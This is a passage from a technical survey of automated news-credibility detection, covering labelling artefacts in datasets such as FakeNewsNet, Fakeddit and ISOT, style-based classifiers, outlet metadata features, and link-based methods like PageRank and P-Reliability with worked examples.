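The BuzzFeed ratings allow a stricter test, since journalists had checked the facts. Suppose a researcher had labelled all articles from the three mainstream outlets "reliable" and those from the six hyperpartisan outlets "unreliable". Leaving aside articles without factual content, 8 of the 814 "reliable" labels (1%) would be wrong. Of the 749 "unreliable" labels, 458 (61%) would be on articles that were mostly true. A perfect fact-checking program would agree with only 70% of the projected labels, while a program that only recognised the nine outlets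 would agree with all of them. The six hyperpartisan outlets were chosen for their partisanship, so the error rate could be lower for outlets chosen for fabricating stories. The example still shows why a high score against projected labels is weak evidence that a classifier can judge articles.

Two good arguments support projected labels. Nørregaard and colleagues point out that news can mislead without stating anything false, for instance by taking facts out of context, so an article that passes a fact-check may still be unreliable. Verhoeven and colleagues add that fact-checked collections contain mostly obvious or popular falsehoods, whereas an outlet's full output resembles what a classifier would encounter in use. They use the noisy labels only to compare a model's performance under different conditions, not to judge individual articles. They assume that a change that hurts accuracy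 on projected labels would also hurt it on labels given to individual articles.

### Selection artefacts

If a dataset's makers choose credible and non-credible articles in different ways, a classifier can learn the difference in selection instead of credibility, even if every label is accurate. This difference is called a selection artefact, and it is a common source of shortcuts.

*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) takes political stories from PolitiFact and entertainment stories from GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity rumours. GossipCop scored stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real), but almost 90% of its scores were below 5 because it concentrated on false rumours. To get enough real stories, the researchers added articles from the entertainment site E! Online and labelled them all as real. The entertainment part has 5,323 fake and 16,817 real articles, compared with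 432 fake and 624 real in the political part.

Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on only the words in FakeNewsNet's headlines. The strongest indicators of "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer", while those for "reliable" included "season", "awards", "at" and "the". A story that mentions Brad Pitt is more likely to have come from a site that checks rumours about him, but the mention is weak evidence of whether the story is true. The model reached about 78% accuracy. BERT, a neural language model that uses word order and context, reached 81% when given the full article as well as the headline. About 75% of the whole collection is labelled real, so if the test data had the same mix, neither model did much better than answering "real" every time.

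Shu's team introduced errors when retrieving articles. GossipCop did not link to the stories it checked, so the team took its headlines, such as "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report", removed the negative words and searched Google for the rest. The search could return a different article from the one GossipCop had rated. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened with a piece labelled unreliable that collects celebrities' reactions to a terror attack in New York, because it reproduces the tweets it describes.

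Fakeddit has a similar weakness on a larger scale. For *r/Fakeddit*, Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) gathered 1,063,106 posts from 22 Reddit forums and labelled each post by the theme of its forum. For example, posts from a forum for satirical headlines count as satire, and posts from a general US news forum count as true. The researchers read ten posts from each forum and dropped the forum if any strayed from its theme. A forum in which one post in ten was off-theme would still pass this check 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). When two of the researchers labelled 150 posts by hand using six categories, they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.54).

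Zhou and colleagues found that simple word counts classified Fakeddit's text with 86.91% accuracy, slightly better than the published BERT result of 86.44%. The most predictive words included "psbattle" and "colorized", which are labels that particular forums put in post titles. Nakamura and colleagues had reported deleting these words, so some must have survived in the data that Zhou's team used.

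Such artefacts are widespread. Thibault and colleagues trained classifiers on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, and flagged six collections of claims and six of longer texts as too easy to predict. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention a politician other than Trump are labelled false. They also found that dates alone predicted labels far too well in several datasets, because the true and false items had been gathered from different periods.

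### Few outlets and falsehoods written to order

Fact-checkers supply many false stories but few true ones, so dataset builders often take true articles from a handful of reputable outlets. In the ISOT dataset, all 21,417 true articles come from Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones come from various sites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged. A classifier can therefore tell the two groups apart by recognising Reuters's house style. According to the survey *Fake News Detection* (2026), models often exceed 99% accuracy on ISOT. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026).

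Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, used 103,219 documents from 223 websites, of which 205 are non-credible and only 18 credible. He took the non-credible sites from PolitiFact's list and the credible ones from a survey of which outlets Americans trusted. Hillary Clinton, immigration and nutrition are more common subjects on the non-credible sites, while cinema and sport are more common on the credible ones.

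Eldifrawi and colleagues designed their dataset to be balanced, with 100 outlets at each of MBFC's three credibility levels and 25,141 articles in total. They also tested whether Llama 3.3, a Meta language model, could identify 60 of the outlets from article text that was not in its training data. It could not, which makes it less likely that the model was simply recalling the outlets' reputations.

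Another way to balance the classes is to pay people to write false stories. For FakeNewsAMT, online workers turned 240 real stories from mainstream outlets such as CNN and Fox News into false ones. The dataset used no fake news from the internet, according to *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021). Each false story has a true counterpart on the same subject, which removes the differences in topic that spoil other datasets. However, a classifier can learn to tell journalists from paid amateurs instead of true stories from false ones, and the amateurs were not trying to deceive anyone.

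Language models now make it faster to build labelled datasets. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) used them to generate articles from 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims on the fact-checking site Snopes. The researchers know which claim each article contains, but the sentences a model adds around it may contain errors that nobody has checked.

The main datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | Unit labelled | Size | Where the labels come from | Main weakness |
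|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | claim | 12,836 | PolitiFact | many claims lack context |
| BuzzFeed-Webis | article | 1,627 | five journalists | nine outlets, seven days |
| MultiDis | article | nearly 2,000 | trained raters | small |
| FakeNewsAMT | article | about 500 | falsehoods written to order | no real fake news |
| FakeNewsNet | article and outlet | 23,196 | PolitiFact, GossipCop, E! Online | celebrity names predict the label |
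| ISOT | outlet | 44,898 | Reuters against flagged sites | one true outlet |
| Przybyła's corpus | outlet | 103,219 | PolitiFact list, survey of trust | 18 credible outlets |
| Fakeddit | forum | 1,063,106 | theme of the forum | forum jargon predicts the label |
| NELA-GT-2022 | outlet | 1,778,361 | MBFC | projected labels, uncleaned text |
| misinfo-general | outlet | 4.2 million | MBFC | projected labels |

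### Opinion, speculation and dead links

Fact-checkers mostly skip opinion and speculation, and when raters do encounter such text, researchers often remove it before training. Potthast and colleagues left out the 64 articles without factual content, 36 of which came from one right-wing site, Eagle Rising. Modzelewski and colleagues excluded articles on which the raters could not reach a verdict. These exclusions are reasonable because a forced label would be arbitrary, but they make the test easier than the real task. Verhoeven and colleagues used a language model to rate the subjectivity of articles in misinfo-general, and about 73% were rated mixed or more subjective. Training a classifier only on checkable text therefore leaves out much of what outlets publish.

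Other articles disappear before researchers can archive them. BuzzFeed's journalists published their ratings with links to Facebook posts, and many of the linked pages had changed by the time Potthast's team tried to archive them. The team recovered articles for 82% of the posts from right-wing outlets and 72% of those from mainstream ones, but only 54% of those from left-wing outlets. Fake news sites are especially short-lived. Fewer than a quarter of the sites on PolitiFact's 2017 list were still active in 2019, and Przybyła had to rely on copies in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. In FakeNewsNet, the text is missing for 7% of fake articles and under 1% of real ones in the entertainment part, and for 3% of fake articles and 15% of real ones in the political part. Such gaps can change the mix of outlets and topics in each class, which creates further selection artefacts.

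Whole datasets can also become unavailable. Some tweet collections contain only identification numbers, and Thibault and colleagues had to leave these out of their keyword test because they could not access the text. Copyright also limits the sharing of news articles. From the 2019 edition onwards, the NELA team replaced some words with "@" so that nobody could use the files to read the news for free. In the 2022 edition, this affects 7 words in every 100 in longer articles. The team withdrew the collections from public download in January 2024, but much of the text survives in misinfo-general, which academic researchers can apply to access.

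## Writing style as a sign of credibility

When a new website publishes its first article, a classifier may have little information except the text. Przybyła argues that the text still reflects the outlet's aims. Most fake news sites want quick attention, for money or for a political goal, and have no long-term relationship with readers to protect. He therefore expects them to favour informal, sensational and emotional language.

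An older explanation comes from the forensic psychologist Udo Undeutsch, who proposed in 1967 that people describe events they have lived through differently from events they have imagined. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) cites work that applies this theory to news. The theory suits witness statements better than news, because reporters mostly describe events they did not see, and many people who repeat a false story believe it.

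Style could also reflect editing. *Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) suggests that editors at trusted outlets remove wording that seems too personal. If so, a style classifier partly detects that an article had no editor, which is a reason for caution but does not make the article false.

Researchers measure style mostly by counting:

- punctuation, quotation marks and words in capitals
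- parts of speech, such as nouns and adverbs, which a tagging program identifies
- signs of complexity, such as sentence length and the school grade a reader would need
- words from dictionaries that group vocabulary into categories such as anger or certainty, of which Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a common choice

Two of the complexity measures have simple formulas:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

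Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

### Early findings on titles and vocabulary

*This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) compared 75 real, 75 fake and 75 satirical political stories, and also used 71 widely shared stories about the 2016 US election that BuzzFeed had collected. In both collections, the fake articles were shorter than the real ones and had shorter, more common words and fewer quotations. Their titles were longer and had more names and more words in capitals. One fake title began "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails" and then listed five alleged crimes. A real one was "Preexisting Conditions and Republican Plans to Replace Obamacare". Horne and Adalı concluded that fake news is aimed at people who read only the title.

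In Horne and Adalı's own collection, a simple classifier using four title features separated real from fake stories with 78% accuracy, and one using four body features reached 71%. On the BuzzFeed stories, body features did better, with 77% against 71% for titles. The samples were so small that either gap could be due to chance. Horne and Adalı also chose the features by looking for differences in the same articles, which inflates the accuracy figures. Potthast and colleagues add that the stories were labelled by outlet, so the classifier may only have learned to tell the outlets apart.

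One of the paper's best-known claims, that fake articles are more repetitive, is doubtful. In its results, fake articles have a higher type-token ratio, which means a more varied vocabulary. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer and words recur, so the fake articles, which were shorter, would probably have scored higher anyway.

*An Exploration of Unreliable News Classification in Brazil and The U.S* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2018), a follow-up study, covered one month of political news from 19 Brazilian and 16 US outlets. It again found that unreliable outlets published shorter articles with longer titles. Its classifiers reached 85% accuracy in Brazil and 72% in the United States. A single classifier for both countries reached 70% with only 18 features, which suggests that some style cues carry over between languages. Reading grade was less consistent across the two studies.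 Unreliable articles had higher grades in both countries, whereas fake articles in the 2017 collection had lower ones. The unreliable articles in the 2018 study had longer sentences, which raise the grade even when the words are simple.

Rashkin and colleagues had far more text. They compared 60,481 articles from seven unreliable sites with 13,995 from an archive of trusted news, and calculated how often each kind of word appeared in the unreliable articles relative to the trusted ones:

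| Kind of word | Unreliable / trusted |
|---|---|
| Swearing | 7.00 |
| "You" | 6.73 |
| "I" | 2.06 |
| Strongly subjective words | 1.51 |
| Hedges | 1.19 |
| Superlatives | 1.17 |
| Money | 0.57 |
| Hearing and speaking, such as "spoke" | 0.50 |
| Numbers | 0.43 |

The pattern is consistent with the idea that unreliable outlets dramatise while trusted ones cite figures and people. But seven sites are a small sample of outlets, however many articles come from them, and three of the seven publish satire. The largest ratio in the table, for swearing, is weak evidence about deception because satire had the most swearing. The trusted archive includes many news agency reports, which typically contain many numbers and much attributed speech.

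The researchers then trained a classifier on words and short phrases to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Its F1 score was 0.91 on outlets it had seen in training and 0.65 on new ones, where guessing would score 0.26. Its strongest cues included "washington" and "on monday" for trusted news, and "vaccines" and "syria" for propaganda. The trusted-news cues reflect habits of news reporting, but the propaganda cues are topics that may disappear from the news within a year.

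### A classifier that cannot see names

Przybyła designed a classifier to judge style without relying on topics or outlet names. He trained it on his corpus of documents from credible and non-credible websites.

A tagging program labels every word as a proper noun, a verb and so on. Instead of the words themselves, the classifier receives the frequencies of single labels, pairs and triples, divided by the length of the document. This removes the names of people and outlets, so "Clinton slams Trump" and "Beyoncé thanks Adele" both become "proper noun, verb, proper noun". Przybyła added a few general measurements, such as average sentence length and the use of capitals.

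Grammatical features alone miss emotional vocabulary, so Przybyła also used the General Inquirer, a 1960s dictionary that sorts 8,640 words into 182 categories. The classifier receives only the frequency of each category, so "idiots" counts the same as any other word in its category.

The dictionary omits many words, so he expanded it with word vectors. These are lists of numbers learned from a large text collection, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. For each category of n words, he trained a small model to recognise members from their vectors, then added the 4n highest-scoring new words. The expanded dictionary has 34,293 words. The vectors came from a separate collection of Google News text, so the credibility labels could not influence which words joined a category. Categories hide topics less completely than parts of speech do, since some contain many words from one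 subject.

**3. A correlation filter.** The first two parts produce 39,235 features. For each feature j, Przybyła recorded whether it occurs in each document (bⱼ = 1) or not (bⱼ = 0), and kept it only if this correlated with the label y:

|cor(bⱼ, y)| > 0.05

Fewer than 5% of the features passed the filter. Because the two classes are about equal in size, a pattern found in only one class passes if it appears in about one document in 400, or roughly 260 of the 103,219 documents in the corpus. Of the non-credible websites, 77 have fewer than 50 documents each, so a quirk of one such site cannot pass unless other sites share it. The habits of a large outlet can still pass, because it has thousands of documents. Applied literally, the filter also discards average sentence length, because that is above zero in every document.

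**4. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty.** The model computes a score pᵢ for each document i, as in the invented example with three features, except that 1 now means "non-credible". Training looks for the weights β that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

N is the number of training documents. The first term is the average penalty for wrong scores, and the second is the L1 penalty, which charges for the size of every weight. A feature gets a weight of exactly zero unless it would reduce the errors enough to justify the charge:

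|(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ| > λ

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in document i, and the scores pᵢ come from the model without that feature. Przybyła chose λ by testing different values on parts of the training data. A pattern that helps with only a handful of documents, such as the standard closing line of a small website, will rarely improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty also leaves a shorter list of weights, which a person can inspect.

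Przybyła inspected how a style classifier scored an article from Freedom Daily, a non-credible site. The words that counted most against the article included "idiots" and "outrage". A model trained on the words themselves also gave weight to "idiots", but it gave large weights to "Barack Obama", "Trump" and "Democrats" as well. The style classifier did rely on one topical word, "collusion", which was tied to the political news of 2017.

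The classifier can still pick up traces of the outlet. When a program extracts text from a web page, it sometimes includes standard elements such as invitations to share or comment, which produce sequences of parts of speech typical of one website. The classifier also cannot tell when a site's style is copied. It gave a low non-credibility score to The Times Mexico, an impostor site that mixes invented stories with articles copied from reputable outlets. Among the credible outlets, Fox News and TheBlaze were closest in style to the non-credible ones.

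### Models that choose their own cues

BERT, by contrast, receives the words themselves. Like other encoders, it converts a text into a list of numbers, which it adjusts during training to best predict the label. If a name in the byline predicts the label better than the tone does, training makes BERT rely more on the name, and BERT has no list of readable weights that would show this.

Encoders can also learn style without hand-built features. Rashkin and colleagues tested this on PolitiFact's ratings of political claims, grouped into mostly true and mostly false. Adding LIWC word counts raised a simple word-based model's macro-F1 on the development data from 0.44 to 0.58. A neural network scored 0.58 without the counts and 0.57 with them, probably because it had already learned the same information from the text.

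Hiding names from a classifier improves its accuracy modestly. On outlets absent from training, Przybyła's style classifier reached 81%, one point more than BERT. His second network did slightly better than both, even though it took ordinary words as input. It scores each sentence separately and averages the results, so a single sentence that names the outlet cannot determine the rating by itself. The clearer advantage of hand-made features is that a researcher can check whether the classifier relies on insults or on names such as Barack Obama.

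### Falsehood, partisanship or genre

Przybyła's labels describe outlets, so his results cannot show whether a particular false article can be identified by its style. Potthast and colleagues could test this with a corpus in which BuzzFeed's journalists had checked each article. They measured parts of speech, common function words, readability, General Inquirer categories, quotations and links, and always tested on outlets that were not in the training data.

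A classifier based on writing style separated hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones fairly well. Its F1 score for the hyperpartisan class was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for calling every article hyperpartisan. To test whether style could also identify false articles, the researchers used only the hyperpartisan outlets. The mainstream outlets had published almost nothing false, so a classifier could have scored well just by recognising mainstream style. Articles rated "mostly false" or "mixture of true and false" counted as fake. The best F1 score for this class was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 for calling every article fake.

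The test included only 291 fake articles from six outlets, and about half as many articles in total as the partisanship test, so it could have missed a weak signal. Przybyła objects that his own results show that style-based detection is worthwhile, and that many of his outlets are not consistently partisan or do not focus on politics. The two findings are compatible, because style can help separate websites that fabricate stories from established newsrooms even if it is useless for telling a partisan website's false articles from its true ones.

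Partisan articles on the left and the right seem to be written in much the same style. When Potthast and colleagues trained a classifier only on right-wing and mainstream articles, it assigned 74% of left-wing articles to the right-wing class. When they trained it on left-wing and mainstream articles, it assigned 66% of right-wing articles to the left-wing class.

Horne and Adalı (2017) found fake news closer in style to satire than to real news, while Potthast's group found fake and real news closer to each other than either was to satire. Horne and Adalı took their fake articles from sites known for fabrication, and Potthast's group took theirs from partisan outlets that also published many true stories, so "fake news" may not have a single style.

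In the misinfo-general dataset, which covers many more outlets, Verhoeven and colleagues used a language model to rate each article's subjectivity and label its main emotion, then compared the results with the outlets' MBFC categories. Subjectivity and emotion both followed political leaning more closely than reliability. The odds of publishing an objective article were 0.34 to 0.68 times as high for unreliable outlets as for reliable ones, but only about 0.25 times as high for left- or right-leaning outlets as for centrist ones.

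If half of the articles from a reliable centrist outlet are objective, these estimates imply a share of 25–40% for an unreliable centrist outlet and about 20% for a reliable partisan one. A classifier that penalises subjective language would then penalise the reliable partisan outlet more than the unreliable centrist one. The estimates rely on a language model to identify subjectivity, and such a model might misclassify partisan vocabulary as opinion.

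Anger, disgust and sadness appeared in all groups of outlets, but were most typical of partisan, less reliable ones. Neutral writing was most typical of reliable centrist outlets. Some outlets don't fit the expected link between tone and reliability. MBFC describes The Sun and the Daily Mirror as sensationalist, but both count as reliable in misinfo-general. Climate Etc, which MBFC says promotes climate change denial, publishes neutral, objective-sounding articles.

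Genre may also confound style-based ratings, because celebrity news is often emotional even when it is accurate. In 2009 the entertainment site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death almost an hour before the television networks confirmed it. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four language models on real articles from the GossipCop part of FakeNewsNet. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly labelled entertainment news as fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

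Rewriting the entertainment articles in the style of hard news changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently. The two models may therefore have reacted to the subject more than to the wording. In a sample of the errors, they often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as weaker evidence. Some of the gap could also come from the labels, since all the E! Online articles in FakeNewsNet were labelled real without being checked.

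### Text written by language models

Writing style indicates credibility only if unreliable outlets write differently from reliable ones. Language models reduce this difference because they can write a false story in the same measured tone as a true one, and an outlet no longer needs trained journalists to sound professional.

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) found that a type of detector that was good at recognising machine-written text was much worse at recognising false statements. The study used language models far weaker than those of 2026. In one experiment, a model added short statements to CNN articles, and people labelled the additions true or false. In another, the researchers used a model to help reverse the meaning of a few statements in New York Times articles. A detector trained on examples of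 each kind had an F1 score of 0.71 for the added statements and between 0.53 and 0.65 for the altered articles, where guessing would score about 0.50. A detector of the same type scored about 0.94 at telling machine-written text from human writing.

Even the 0.71 was partly an artefact of length, because false additions tended to be longer. On additions of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. A volunteer who judged the additions from the text alone scored 0.68, and another who could look up facts scored 0.84. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that outside evidence helps in cases where style does not.

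Evidence that a machine wrote a text does not show whether the text is true, because honest publishers use language models too. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) describes research in which fake news detectors often accepted fake news written by people but flagged machine-written text because of its language patterns. Lai cites a 2023 experiment in which detectors also rejected real news that a language model had paraphrased. A careful newsroom that polishes its articles with a language model could therefore get a lower score than a person who writes hoaxes without one.

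Rewriting can also make fake news harder for detectors to identify. In another 2023 experiment that Lai reviews, language models rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets, and the F1 scores of leading detectors fell by up to 38%.

Training detectors on machine-written examples may not be a lasting solution, because machine text has no single style. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (2025) found that the vocabulary of machine text differs from that of human-written news and varies with how the text is generated. The comparison used word clouds, which are a rough measure, but it suggests that a detector trained on one kind of machine text could miss another.

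The large datasets are also too old to show how well style indicates credibility now. Przybyła's documents date from 2017. The articles in misinfo-general end in 2022, and Verhoeven and colleagues warn that the collection probably misses news written by language models.

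## The outlet's record and its place in the web

Outlet features include a website's age, whether it has a Wikipedia page and whether established newsrooms link to it. These take much longer to acquire than the tone of a newspaper, which anyone can give a false story within seconds using a language model. An outlet's features are the same for its careful articles and its invented ones, so they can help to rate outlets but not to tell one outlet's articles apart.

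### Five kinds of information about 1,066 outlets

Baly and colleagues compared the main kinds of outlet information in 2018. They grouped MBFC's ratings of factual reporting into three levels, which gave 256 outlets rated low, 268 mixed and 542 high. For each outlet they collected:

- 10 to 100 articles (94,814 in all), summarised as the averages of 141 features, mostly of style
- its Wikipedia page, if any, converted to word vectors
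- its Twitter profile, including the account's age, verification, activity and description, and whether the profile linked back to the outlet's website
- its web address, including the length, the number of digits and hyphens, and endings such as ".gov" or ".co"
- its traffic, measured by its rank on Alexa, a service that listed websites by popularity

About 64% of the outlets had a Wikipedia page and 94% a Twitter account. The address features come from research on phishing, in which fraudulent websites pose as banks or shops to steal passwords. Some hoax sites also imitate real ones, as ABCnews.com.co did with ABC News. A search for its Twitter account could return the real broadcaster's, but that profile links to a different address, and one of the classifier's features captured this mismatch.

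The classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes with the widest possible margin on either side. In the version that generally worked best, it rates a new outlet x by comparing it with training outlets xᵢ:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−g‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the training outlet's class, and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two outlets' features. Training sets b and the weights αᵢ, and the researchers tune g, which controls how quickly a training outlet's influence falls with distance. The sign of f(x) gives the class, so a new outlet mostly gets the rating of training outlets with similar profiles. Combining several two-class machines allows three credibility levels.

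The researchers divided the outlets into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They ran the test with each kind of information alone, and then with everything except that kind:

| Information | Macro-F1 alone (%) | Macro-F1 of all the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Article bodies | 58.0 | 56.2 (without any article features) |
| Wikipedia | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Twitter | 48.2 | 59.5 |
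| Web address | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| Traffic | 22.5 | 59.9 |
| Everything together | 59.9 | |
| Always the most common rating | 22.5 | |

Articles were the best single source, but removing Wikipedia lowered the score most, because removing a source lowers the score only by what the other sources cannot make up for. Twitter did fairly well alone but added only 0.4 points to the other sources combined, probably because an established outlet tends to have both an active account and a Wikipedia page. The web address was weaker alone but added 2.7 points, so it must contain information that the others lack.

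Removing Wikipedia and removing articles gave results only 0.2 points apart, too close to rank the two. Their order reverses when measured by accuracy, where the difference is equivalent to one outlet in 1,066. More importantly, all the outlet features together added less than two points to the result from article bodies alone. The full system still misrated about a third of the outlets.

Knowing only whether an outlet has a Wikipedia page gave 59.1% accuracy, more than all 308 Twitter features together (54.8%). The text of the page helped further, since it may describe an outlet's history and ideology or call it satirical. In such cases the classifier's output partly reflects the judgement of Wikipedia's editors. MBFC's reviewers could have consulted the same page, which would make the classifier's agreement with MBFC less impressive.

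Traffic may have failed as a feature because of how the researchers encoded it. They used 1 divided by the Alexa rank, which gives 0.001 for the thousandth most popular website and 0.000001 for the millionth, so nearly every outlet gets a value close to zero. Using the logarithm of the rank would have spread the outlets out.

### Audiences, registration and hosting

Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2020) added information about audiences in a second system, described in *What Was Written vs. Who Read It*. They collected the self-descriptions of 5,000 Twitter followers per outlet, viewing figures from YouTube, and Facebook's estimates of how many users interested in each outlet were liberal or conservative. They also replaced most hand-made text features with BERT and dropped the outlets that MBFC placed just left or right of centre, which left 864.

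Audience data alone predicted factual reporting poorly, with macro-F1 scores of 42.2% for followers' self-descriptions and 27.2% for the Facebook estimates. Audience data were more useful when combined with other features, although the paper is inconsistent about how much. Its text attributes the best score, 67.3%, to articles and Twitter profiles combined with Wikipedia. However, the row numbers and feature counts in its results table match that score to articles and profiles combined with audience data, and the Wikipedia combination to 65.5%. Either way, adding audience data or Wikipedia improved on the 61.5% from articles and profiles alone. Adding both gave 64.1%, less than adding either one.

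For political bias, audience data raised macro-F1 from 81.3% to 84.3%. People often state their politics in their profiles and tend to follow outlets they agree with, so it makes sense that followers reveal an outlet's leaning better than its accuracy.

Every website also leaves technical records, which show when its address was registered and for how long, where its server is, and who issued its security certificate. Hounsel and colleagues used such data in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020). Sánchez-Cortés, Burdisso and colleagues report in *Mapping the Media Landscape* (2024) that Hounsel's team found the lifespan of a website's address contributed a great deal to identifying disinformation.

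Domain registration data have a practical advantage over Wikipedia pages and follower counts because they exist before a website publishes anything. But a classifier that relies heavily on a domain's lifespan will flag an honest newsroom in its first month for the same reason it flags a hoax site.

### Inputs that closed or changed

Many of these inputs came from companies that have since withdrawn them. Chawla, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) complained in *Belittling the Source* that Alexa ranks were not free to use, and the service later shut down. In 2021, YouTube stopped showing dislikes, which the 2020 system had used as an audience feature. For *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) wanted to run both of Baly's systems on a larger set of outlets, but they could not compute the features because access to Twitter, Facebook and YouTube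 data was restricted.

The meaning of an input can also change over time. Baly's team expected fake news sites to avoid Twitter verification because it required them to reveal who they were. Since late 2022 Twitter, now called X, has sold the check mark to subscribers. A classifier trained on the old profiles would still treat it as a sign of an established outlet. The loss is small in this case, because verification alone scored no better in 2018 than having an account.

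### PageRank

Links between websites are harder for one company to withdraw, because anyone with a large enough copy of the web can count them. The best-known link measure is PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank search results. It gives a website a high score if many websites link to it, especially if these have high scores themselves:

PR(s) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(s′)/L(s′)

The sum covers every website s′ that links to s, L(s′) is the number of websites that s′ links to, and N is the total number of websites. The constant d is usually 0.85. PR(s) is the share of time an imaginary reader would spend on s if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random website.

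Consider four invented websites. A is a reliable newspaper, B is a hoax site, and nobody has rated C or D. A links only to C, B links only to D, and D links only to B. C links to A and also to D, perhaps to debunk one of its stories. Each website starts with a score of 0.25. In the first round, D receives all of B's score and half of C's:

PR(D) = 0.15/4 + 0.85 × (0.25 + 0.25/2) = 0.356

Repeating the calculation until the scores stop changing gives:

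| Website | Start | After one round | Final PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reliable) | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.084 |
| B (hoax) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.391 |
| C (unrated) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.109 |
| D (unrated) | 0.250 | 0.356 | 0.416 |

The hoax site and its ally D score far higher than the newspaper because they link only to each other and C's link adds to their total. PageRank counts links regardless of why they were made, so widely read satire and gossip sites can also score well.

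Google used to show a rounded PageRank score from 0 to 10 in its browser toolbar. *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Depression Websites* compared this score with other measures of health websites. By 2018 Google had stopped publishing the scores, so researchers now compute their own.

### Spreading known ratings along links

Burdisso's team adapted the idea so that links carry ratings instead of importance. They built a network from 103 million news articles, published in August of each year from 2019 to 2022. It contains 17,057 English-language news websites and 909,354 connections. Each connection has a weight w(s′, s), the share of the links on s′ that lead to s. One of the two best methods, P-Reliability, computes a score ρ for every website:

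ρ(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ w(s′, s) ρ(s′)

The starting value r(s) is 1 for a website rated reliable, −1 for one rated unreliable and 0 for an unrated one. The constant γ sets how much of a rating passes along each link. A final score above 0 means "reliable", and any other score means "unreliable".

For the four invented websites, r is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C and D. With γ = 0.2, the scores settle at 1.02 for A and −1.04 for B. The unrated websites then get:

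ρ(C) = 0.2 × 1.02 = 0.20

ρ(D) = 0.2 × (−1.04) + 0.2 × ½ × 0.20 = −0.19

D had the highest PageRank of the four, but this method classes it as unreliable because most of its incoming weight comes from a hoax site. C's link raises D's score slightly, even if C was debunking D. The best values of γ in the real network were between 0.15 and 0.3, so ratings faded quickly with distance and only close neighbours had much effect.

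The team also tried the reverse, scoring websites by what they link to. This was less accurate, probably because hoax sites often link to real newspapers, which seldom link back. In I-Reliability, the other leading method, each website divides its rating among the websites it links to, as if investing it. Each of those websites then returns what it received to all the websites that link to it, so websites that cite the same places end up with similar scores.

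*DistrustRank* (2018) starts with a small set of websites that fact-checkers had found unreliable. It runs a version of PageRank biased towards these sites on a network that connects websites by similarity.

Burdisso's team tested its methods on the outlets from the 2018 study that also appeared in its network, counting "mixed" outlets as unreliable. Macro-F1 was 72.7% for P-Reliability and 72.8% for I-Reliability, compared with 67.9% for the 2018 system retrained on the same outlets. Combining links with the older features gave 77.5%. The link methods never labelled a reliable outlet unreliable, but they identified at most 39% of the less reliable ones.

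Those figures cover only outlets in the network, and most unreliable outlets were missing from it:

| MBFC factual reporting | Outlets in the 2018 study | Also in the link network |
|---|---|---|
| High | 542 | 294 (54%) |
| Mixed | 268 | 85 (32%) |
| Low | 256 | 21 (8%) |

The same happened in the team's larger set of 5,332 rated websites, where the network contained 67% of the reliable ones but only 12% of the unreliable ones. Link methods therefore could not rate most of the outlets that a user would want to catch. An outlet's absence from the network is some evidence that it is unreliable, but a classifier that used this evidence would also penalise 248 outlets with high ratings.

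The paper's headline result is a rank correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's scores, where 1 would mean the same order. But for that test the researchers used all their known ratings as starting values, including those of the outlets being ranked. When they removed those outlets' ratings, the correlation fell to 0.67. Ordinary PageRank, which uses no ratings, reached 0.54, so a good part of the agreement with NewsGuard comes from how prominent an outlet is.

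Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues applied the same methods to MBFC's ratings of factual reporting. Their best accuracy was 98.1%, but this seems to exclude the "mixed" outlets, because the 83.8% accuracy they report for always predicting "high" matches the 2,121 high and 408 low outlets alone. The F1 score was 0.99 for high outlets and 0.77 for low ones. They swap the two classes in the text, so they wrongly conclude that the method finds almost every outlet with low factual reporting.

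### Links across the wider web

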